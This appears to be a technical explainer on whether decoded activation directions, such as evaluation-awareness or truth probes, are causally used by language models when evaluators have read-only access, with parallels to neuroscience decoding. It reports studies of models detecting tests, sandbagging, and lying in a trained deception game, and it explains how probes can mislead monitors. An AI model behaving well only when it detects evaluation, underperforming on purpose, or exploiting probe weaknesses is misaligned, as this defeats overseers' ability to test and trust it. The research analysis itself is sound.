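# Testing whether a decoded concept direction is used when activations can only be read

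## The question and the kinds of read-only access

Researchers use decoding to find out what information a neural network or a brain carries. They record the activity of many units at once, fit a simple statistical model to the recordings, and check whether the model can recover some feature of the input, such as the picture an animal saw or the tense of a sentence. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method flourished in research on language models between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of the information present in networks. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of that information.

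A system can carry a signal without using it. To test whether a system uses a signal, researchers usually alter the signal and see whether behaviour changes, which requires control over the system's internals. Neuroscientists who analyse another laboratory's recordings lack that control, as do most outside organisations that assess an AI company's models, so both have to rely on what they can read.

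An evaluator might receive a log from an AI company containing several thousand prompts, the model's replies, and the model's internal state for each prompt at one layer (one of its successive stages of computation). Some prompts come from safety tests and the rest from ordinary users, and the evaluator finds a direction in the space of internal states that separates the two groups. Safety researchers call the ability to tell testing from real deployment evaluation awareness. They worry about it because a test is worthless if the model behaves well only when it detects one. The evaluator therefore wants to know whether this model acts on the difference.

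Finding such a direction is easier than showing that the model uses it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found one in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by subtracting its average internal state in deployment contexts from its average state in testing contexts. They scored the direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone. They had picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the gap is wide. These scores measure how well the direction separates the two kinds of prompt, not whether it affects what the model does.

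### Definitions and a worked example

An activation is the numerical state of a layer of a network, or the recorded activity of a neural population, at one moment. It is a list of numbers, h = (h₁, …, h_d), and in a large language model d runs into the thousands. A direction is a vector v of the same length that the investigator takes to stand for a concept. The projection is the inner product of the two:

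s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

This single number gives the position of the activation along the direction, when v has length 1. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict the concept from activations. The common logistic form turns a projection into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h · w + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, so that w is itself a direction. Decodability is the degree to which a concept can be predicted from activations.

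Suppose a layer has only two units, and its activations average (4, 3) on test-like prompts and (1, −1) on ordinary prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The test-like average projects to 4.8 and the ordinary average to −0.2, and the midpoint, 2.3, can serve as a threshold. A new prompt with activation (2, 3) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, which is on the test-like side. A probe with w = v and b = −2.3 gives a probability of 0.79 that this prompt is test-like.

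Real studies do the same in more dimensions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations at the end of each prompt and scaled the result to length 1. Projecting activations onto this direction separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models they tried.

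A system uses the signal along a direction if changing that signal alone would change the system's behaviour. A correlate is a signal that varies with the concept but does not affect the behaviour in question. In the two-unit layer, the effect of a change along v depends on what the next layer takes as input. If the next layer takes only h₁, the change reaches it. If it takes 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, the change has no effect, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The activations and the probe's accuracy are the same in both cases.

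Whether a model uses a decoded signal always depends on the behaviour in question. The signal might affect the reasoning the model writes out but not whether it refuses a request.

### What ablation and steering would do

An intervention sets or alters activity directly. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, giving h′ = h − (h · v)v. It turns (2, 3) into (−0.16, 0.12), whose projection is zero. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving h′ = h + αv. With α = −5, (2, 3) becomes (−1, −1), which projects to −1.4, well on the ordinary side. The model then continues from the edited state, and the investigator compares its replies with the unedited ones. A next layer that reads h₁ now receives −1 instead of 2, while one that reads 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ receives −0.2 with or without the edit. In brains, the counterparts are inactivation, which silences tissue, and stimulation,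 which activates it.

A direction that decodes well can pass or fail such tests. When Nguyen's group instructed their model to sandbag (underperform on purpose) on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The model was following an instruction, though, so the result is weak evidence about a model that underperforms because it has recognised a test.

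Heidari and colleagues got a different result when they studied awareness of being evaluated. A second language model scored how far each reply showed this awareness, from 0 to 3. Steering four of the models raised the average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Without steering, however, the projection hardly correlated with the score across prompts. The coefficient stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and random directions correlated more strongly in four of the six models. Someone who could only read the log would have called the direction a correlate. The steering result also has a weakness, because at full strength the added vector was as long as an average activation, and strong steering made some models return empty or degenerate replies.

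Editing at a single layer can also miss an effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), adding the direction at one layer barely changed behaviour in three model families. But when it was added at three layers at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's ability to tell evaluation from deployment fell from 0.676 to 0.552. A random control had no such effect.

### What read-only access can include

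An investigator with read-only access can observe activations but cannot alter them. Which tests are possible depends on what else the investigator can do, and this varies widely.

The most limited access is a fixed log of activations and outputs. A researcher can use it to check whether the projection predicts behaviour from case to case, but not to separate factors that always occur together in it. Prompt format is a known confounder. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes labelled more than 94% of deployment prompts as evaluation when those prompts were formatted like a benchmark. If every test prompt in a log looks like a benchmark and no ordinary prompt does, the log can't reveal that a probe is detecting format instead of evaluation.

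An evaluator who can choose inputs can write the missing cases, such as a genuine request laid out like an exam question or a test in casual language. The evaluator can then see which attribute the projection follows and which the behaviour follows. But a new prompt changes many signals inside the model at once, so this is weaker evidence than editing one direction.

Readings from several layers let the investigator follow a signal towards the output and make it less likely that they miss the layers where the signal is strongest. Across 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the strongest probe was a median of 46% of the way through the network, so a log of the final layer alone could miss much of that signal.

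Checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) add a comparison over time, and separate models add a comparison across systems. Both comparisons can show whether the direction and the behaviour appear together. Heidari's group found the separation between evaluation and deployment already present in the base versions of two Olmo models. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the separation sharpened and replies that showed awareness became more frequent, but fine-tuning also changes a great deal else in a model.

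In the last position, the investigator can see the weights or gradients but cannot run the model with edited activations. A gradient gives the rate at which an output y changes as each unit changes, so its inner product with v predicts the effect of a small step along v. In the two-unit example, the gradient of h₁ is (1, 0), and its inner product with v is 0.6. A step of −5 should then change the output by −3, matching the result of steering. For the other readout, the predicted change is zero. Real networks, unlike this toy layer, are nonlinear, so the prediction holds only near the activation where the investigator computed the gradient. Anyone with a full copy of the weights could normally run the edits too, so this position arises mainly when a contract or an interface prevents it.

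### What outside evaluators can see

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. To fill this gap, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs, and they also include checkpoints in this category. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each possible next word), fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and observation of internal activations. White-box access adds gradients and the ability to change internal states. Reading activations without editing them therefore falls under grey-box access.

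The three access levels defined by Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, pair these depths with increasing amounts of information about the model. AL2, the grey-box level, includes fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and responses from safety filters. Activations and gradients are added only at AL3, so an evaluator who may read activations and nothing more falls between the two levels. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues regarded AL2 as the state of the art and wrote that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. For both claims they relied on public information, and they acknowledged that companies might be giving different access.

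The labels for these kinds of access are imprecise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to full activations, weights and architecture, without mentioning edits, so an evaluator offered it still has to ask which operations the interface permits. The paper describes both grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited". *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface on secure hardware that would expose "analytical signals" while keeping the raw parameters hidden. Whether it would support ablation would depend on which signals and commands its designers include.

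Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats reading and editing activations as separate kinds of access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging. It also asks for steerable endpoints where the developer already steers its own model internally. Its argument for access to activations rests partly on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken evaluation awareness at 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%. The 6.5% figure comes from reading internal states, so its meaning for behaviour is uncertain.

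Outside evaluators have also had little access to checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire is to embed interpretability researchers and analyse model internals, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This goes beyond the access Charnock's group could find in January, but how far beyond is unclear, because Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the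 four and the phrase "deep access" unexplained.

### Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists have similar kinds of access. An archive of old recordings is a fixed log. An experimenter who shows chosen images to an animal controls the inputs, and simultaneous recordings from several brain areas are like activations from several layers. Recordings over weeks of learning resemble checkpoints, although electrodes shift and may stop recording the original neurons. Wiring diagrams of neural tissue loosely correspond to visible weights, but they are not enough on their own to compute a gradient.

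Research with human patients combines these kinds of access. Surgeons implant electrodes in some people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures, and researchers can record from the electrodes while the patient looks at pictures or makes decisions. The researchers choose the task, but surgeons place the electrodes according to clinical need, and any stimulation must be compatible with the patient's care and have their consent.

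In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) hold that a pattern of activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. They divide the brain's processing around a region of interest into an encoder, which produces the region's activity from sensory input, and a decoder, which turns that activity into behaviour. A researcher's classifier usually maps the activity back to the stimulus instead, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution against treating it as a model of what the brain does.

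A successful linear classifier indicates that the information is available, meaning that a downstream neuron with input from enough of the population could read it out. How much this shows depends on the test data. Retinal activity is enough to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog, though the retina does not sort images by animal. Decoding is evidence that a region separates the categories only if the classifier also works on cats and dogs that were not in its training data.

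A fitted direction can also give weight to units that carry no information about the concept. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a brain scan with two voxels, which are small blocks of tissue. One voxel carries the signal plus noise, and the other carries only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. A good linear classifier gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight, because subtracting it cancels noise. Downstream regions need not weight the units in the same way as the classifier.

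The region under study need not lie on every causal path from input to behaviour. In the primate visual system, about a third of all possible pairs of cortical areas are connected, so signals have many ways around any one area. An input can therefore affect behaviour through a bypass path, one that avoids the direction under test, and a recording would still show the projection onto that direction changing together with the behaviour.

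## Why decoding alone cannot show use

A decoding result links an input to an activation. To establish use, an investigator also has to show that the input affects the behaviour through this direction. Statisticians call this mediation, and the possible mediator here is the activation's projection onto the direction. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that most systems neuroscientists have mediation in mind even when they talk only of encoding. When these neuroscientists say that neurons encode a stimulus, they usually also mean that other neurons decode the signal and that behaviour depends on it.

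A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, can show the alternatives. In the evaluator's log, the prompt is the input, the projection onto the evaluation-awareness direction is the possible mediator, and refusal is the behaviour. An accurate probe supports an arrow from the prompt to the projection. If the model uses the direction, there is also an arrow from the projection to refusal. But the prompt may also affect refusal through a bypass path that does not include the projection. For example, the model might refuse requests about explosives, and the test prompts might mention explosives more often. Or the projection and refusal may have a hidden common cause. An earlier layer might register formal wording, which raises the projection and separately makes refusal more likely. In either case, the projection would predict refusal even with no arrow between them.

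*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions brain recordings can support. If experimenters randomise the stimulus, any feature of brain activity that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. No matching rule exists for behaviour, because experimenters cannot randomise a subject's response. A feature that varies with the response may cause it, or the two may share a hidden cause.

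A negative finding is more informative than a positive one. According to Weichwald and colleagues, a feature that is statistically independent of the response does not cause it, provided that no effects cancel exactly. But independence is a stricter condition than low correlation, so the weak correlations that Heidari's group found do not rule out use.

### Two systems with the same log

Two systems can use different signals and still produce identical logs. Suppose a concept is 1 for test prompts and 0 for ordinary ones. In both systems, a layer has two coordinates, a and b, that both equal the concept on every logged prompt. System A outputs a, and system B outputs b.

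| Case | a | b | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test prompt with a ablated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New prompt on which a and b differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The log contains only ordinary and test prompts. In both systems, a predicts the concept and the behaviour perfectly. Any statistic computed from the log is the same for A and B, and more prompts of the same kinds would not distinguish them. Ablating a changes A's output but not B's.

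A new input can also distinguish the systems if a and b differ on it. Suppose a responds to an exam-like layout and b to an artificial scenario. On a genuine request laid out like an exam question, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. But if a and b are copies of one earlier value, they agree on every input, and the investigator would need to make an edit or inspect the weights. The two systems would then behave alike on every prompt, so the difference between them would matter mainly to someone who planned to remove a.

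A probe may find a direction that is neither a nor b. Ordinary probe training penalises large weights, so it would split the weight equally between the coordinates, giving the direction (0.71, 0.71). Ablating this direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and changes both systems. The result would be true of the fitted direction, but it would not show which coordinate either system uses.

Trained networks can also contain decodable information that their accuracy does not depend on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. Sharma and colleagues could decode the position of that bracket, the depth of nesting and the distance between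 matching brackets. On harder versions of the task, their depth probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, yet ablating the depth directions did not lower accuracy. The position of the open bracket was also reflected in the network's attention, the weights that control how much it draws on each earlier token. Blocking attention to that position cut accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen position.

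Calling depth unused would still be too strong. When Sharma and colleagues edited the vectors from which the network computes attention, they found that the depth and distance directions helped determine where it attended. The main comparison is also uneven, because one intervention removes directions and the other blocks an attention link. The networks also had only two layers and one attention head, and the tasks depended on retrieving a single token.

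High probe accuracy may not even show which layer to test. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full activation reached its ceiling at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The probe's weights are not a reliable guide either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truthfulness probe into many simpler features. Features selected using activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction.

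### Recording only some of the neurons

Systems A and B are ambiguous even though the log contains every coordinate. Most brain recordings also miss nearly all the neurons. Jones and Kording start from an ideal case in which the stimulus, the recorded activity and the behaviour are the only variables. An investigator could then calculate the effect of the activity on behaviour from a ratio of two covariances. They argue that this estimate can be arbitrarily wrong once other neurons can carry the stimulus's effect.

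The error has no limit. For example, a stimulus might raise the activity of a recorded neuron by 0.1 and that of an unrecorded neuron by 1. Behaviour depends only on the unrecorded neuron and also rises by 1. An analyst who attributes the whole change to the recorded neuron calculates an effect of 1 / 0.1 = 10 units of behaviour per unit of activity, when the true effect is zero. If the recorded neuron had responded half as strongly, the estimate would have been 20.

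Sparse recording can also distort the signal itself. According to the mathematical analysis in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), estimates of a few underlying variables reconstructed from a very small sample of neurons can be far from their true values, even when the investigator knows the equations that govern the network.

An evaluator of a language model may have a more complete record than an electrode provides. If the log holds every unit of a layer at every token position, it contains everything that later layers receive, so any path that bypasses the decoded direction must run through other directions in that layer. However, many logs keep only the activation at the last token, and later layers can also use activations at earlier tokens through attention. Such a log omits part of the system, much as an electrode recording does.

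Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation believable. The activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, the behaviour should disappear when experimenters inactivate the neurons, it should appear when they activate them, and parallel pathways should not show the same activity. An investigator with read-only access can establish the correlation and search parallel pathways for the same activity as far as the recording extends. Jones and Kording regard experiments that combine all four kinds of evidence as rare and generally not feasible in mammals.

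### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, often described as a ladder. Associational questions ask what varies with what, interventional questions ask what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on language model internals, using refusal as its example.

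Suppose a researcher labels a set of prompts by whether the model refused, and finds that activations at one layer predict the label. This associational evidence shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and refusal. If the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value and the refusal rate changes, this interventional evidence shows that changing the activation there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.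 Answering it requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same, and the answer covers only that case.

The claim that a model uses a concept direction is interventional, meaning that it concerns what would happen if the direction were changed. Observational evidence, including successful decoding, does not by itself support such a claim. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine interventional quantities. Read-only work can still sometimes support a causal conclusion if the investigator adds assumptions. Weichwald and colleagues give the example of assuming that there are no hidden common causes, which they call "rather strong", and the conclusion is only as secure as that assumption.

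An evaluator who chooses the prompts is intervening on the input, and Joshi and colleagues classify this as an intervention. It can show that a change of wording changes the reply, but not whether the effect passed through the direction.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, or 47% if they discount conventional phrases. Papers commonly reported a probing result with a verb such as "encodes". Language models did most of the annotation, and their annotations agreed only moderately with one another. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were right.

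### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the same inference in brain imaging the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so representation in their sense is close to use. They quote versions of the dictum from several influential studies and reviews.

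The argument for the dictum is that a downstream neuron can add up weighted inputs, roughly as a linear classifier does, and so could read out the same information. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers use any difference between conditions, including some that the brain does not use. In one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) but only 65% from area MT. Yet most MT neurons respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. Decoding can also miss information that is present. Single-neuron recordings in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not recover it from brain scans of those areas.

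Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions an even less selective result, in which reinforcement (whether an outcome was rewarding) was decoded from 30% of all the voxels in the brain. Weiskopf accepts that such activity may be a reliable sign of a mental process, much as a biomarker is a sign of a disease, but he objects to treating it as part of the mechanism.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the problem to a mistake about who receives the signal. In a thermostat, the current in the wire carries information because the heater responds to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, an engineer who measured the average current would be measuring the wrong thing, however well it tracked the temperature. An experimenter's classifier is likewise only one possible receiver of neural activity.

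Linking decoding to behaviour strengthens the evidence for use. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the shapes of objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, researchers could decode the shape's category on trials where people answered correctly but not on trials where they made mistakes. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not differ between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that behaviour may depend on the signal in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues still do not think this is enough to show use, because a region can carry information that merely correlates reliably with the information the brain uses.

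One proposed way to get evidence of use is to test whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour in line with a psychological model. In one such model, people decide faster about stimuli that lie farther from the boundary between two categories. Two studies measured how far each activity pattern lay from a classifier's boundary and found that people responded faster when the distance was greater. Another study compared the similarity of activity patterns with people's judgements of how similar the pictured objects were.

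This is a harder test than plain decoding, because a signal that only separates two categories could fail it. But it still does not distinguish system A from system B, because if a and b are graded signals that always have the same value, distance along a will predict reaction times in both systems. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that the existing studies are enough to draw conclusions about representation.

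### Noisy neurons and fixed activations

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Neuroscientists can therefore hold the stimulus fixed and test whether the remaining variation correlates with the animal's decision. This is called a choice correlation. The stimulus cannot explain it, but a hidden common cause still could. For example, the animal's arousal might affect both the neuron and the decision.

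A language model offers no such variation. Its input tokens (words and word fragments) essentially fix its activations, because each layer is a function of the layer before. Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt 100 times and the model refuses in 60 of them. The replies differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. At the end of the prompt, the projection is the same in all 100 runs, apart from tiny numerical differences, so it can't be used to predict which runs end in refusal. It might still be part of the reason the refusal rate is 60% and not 20%, but an evaluator could find that out only by comparing prompts or versions of the model.

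Useful variation in a model therefore has to come from its inputs, its sampled text or its training. Different prompts could always affect behaviour through a path that bypasses the direction. With sampled text, once the model has written "I can't help", those words become part of its input and shape every later activation. A projection measured after that point may predict refusal perfectly because the refusal has already begun. Measuring before the replies diverge avoids this problem, but the activations are then identical because the text so far is the same. Training produces versions of the model with different activations for the same prompt, but it also changes the later layers that turn those activations into behaviour.

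## Fitting the direction so that it can be tested

Investigators have to fit a direction before they can test whether a model uses it, and different methods give different directions from the same activations. If a poorly fitted direction mostly captures noise, projections onto it will not predict behaviour, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

### Three ways to fit a direction

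The simplest method is the difference of means, which gave the direction in the earlier two-unit example. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, the direction is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression looks for the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels. If yⱼ is the label of example j (1 or 0) and pⱼ is the probability that the probe gives to label 1, the method minimises

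−Σⱼ [yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives low probabilities to the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights, a technique called regularisation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ridge regression has the same penalty but predicts a number fⱼ, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a yes-or-no label. It minimises

Σⱼ (hⱼ · w + b − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

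With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

For yes-or-no concepts, logistic regression and the difference of means often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model, the average similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases. It was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped more.

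Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain one reason for the difference. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then changes the projection onto the truth direction. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel this change, which improves prediction but moves the fitted direction away from the truth direction. The difference of means makes no such adjustment. In Llama-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that it classified about as well as logistic regression, and that editing activations along it affected the output more than editing along the logistic regression direction.

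### Decoder weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered this problem in brain recordings, as in the two-voxel example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple version. One channel records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second channel records only the distractor, so x₂ = d. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights, (1, −1), are equal in size.

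In another of their examples, the decoder gives the channel without the signal twice the weight of the channel with it. Including the channel without the signal raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the experimental condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

To find out where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights w into an activation pattern a:

a ∝ Σₓ w

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the recorded activity, which holds the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. Suppose s has variance 1, d has variance 4, and the two are independent. The first channel then has variance 5, the second has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. This gives

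a ∝ (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly assigns the signal to the first channel alone.

The conversion also worked in simulations with 64 channels. Without a penalty, the correlation between the decoder's weights and the true pattern was 0.44. A penalty raised it to at most 0.76, so the weights still did not show the signal's pattern accurately. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

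An investigator who fits a difference of means already has a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, prove that converting the weights of the standard linear discriminant gives a vector proportional to μ₁ − μ₀. They also define a family of directions that runs between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ_W is the covariance within the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted to cancel noise, and a very large λ gives the difference of means.

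Sadeghi and Becker tested this family on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction could do better just by disrupting the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

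These results support using the difference of means as a default when investigators cannot intervene, but its projection can be noisy. In the heartbeat example, projecting onto the pattern (1, 0) gives s + d, while the decoder weights recover s exactly. It makes sense to compute both projections and check whether they relate to behaviour in the same way. Neither projection can separate the concept from its correlates. Haufe and colleagues note that a pattern also highlights channels that reflect other brain processes correlated with the one under study.

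### Choosing the penalty without interventions

The strength of the penalty can decide whether a fitted direction has any effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that regression probes without a penalty favour directions along which activations barely vary. Their analysis divides activation space into principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose projections are uncorrelated. The ridge weight on one component is

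w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and n is the number of examples. In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns this small covariance into a large weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.001 will typically have a chance covariance of about 0.00001 with the target. Dividing by the component's variance, 0.000001, gives a weight of about 10. A component with variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. Setting λ = 100 adds 0.01 to both denominators, and the weights become about 0.001 and 0.495.

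Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses directions fitted to year of birth, with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They took the activations for two people and replaced the first person's component along the direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's. They also trained a direction specifically to succeed at these swaps.

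| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Error after the swap | Angle from the swap-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty decoded best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. Steering with unpenalised directions also had almost no effect in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, where those directions were almost perpendicular to the ones trained on interventions. The evidence covers only one large model and only numerical targets, whereas most probes used in practice are logistic.

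Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best intervention results, but an investigator with read-only access cannot intervene. The usual alternative, choosing it by accuracy on new examples, helps only sometimes. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed. In the small transformer, though, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though its directions had no effect.

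Without interventions, an investigator can still look for signs of a bad fit. One sign is very low variance along the direction. In Llama, the variance was 0.02 for the unpenalised probe and 3.83 for the ridge probe. High variance does not prove that a direction is good, however, since the component with the most variance (25,570) had little to do with birth year. The investigator can also fit the direction separately on two halves of the data. Chance covariances should not recur in both halves, but a stable correlate would, so this check cannot detect one.

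The later tests are also worth repeating over a wide range of penalties, because a verdict that changes with the penalty is fragile. As the penalty λ grows, the ridge direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target, which for a yes-or-no concept is proportional to the difference of means. In Llama, the largest penalties moved the direction away from the swap-trained one again, so a larger penalty is not always safer. Penalties should also be scaled to the data before comparing models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

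### When concept and correlate coincide

No fitting method can separate a concept from a correlate if the two have the same label on every training example. This problem, called aliasing, causes the same ambiguity as the two systems with identical logs, but it arises earlier, when the investigator fits the direction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game about deception to demonstrate the problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes which letter stands for which value on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

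On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will rank the trials in exactly the wrong order for truth. On these trials, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on new rival trials. A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In four other reward-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ally-trained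 probes scored at most 0.056 and mixed-trained probes scored 1.000.

Aliasing does not always produce this reversal. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the recovery with mixed data could be due to the extra data rather than the mixing.

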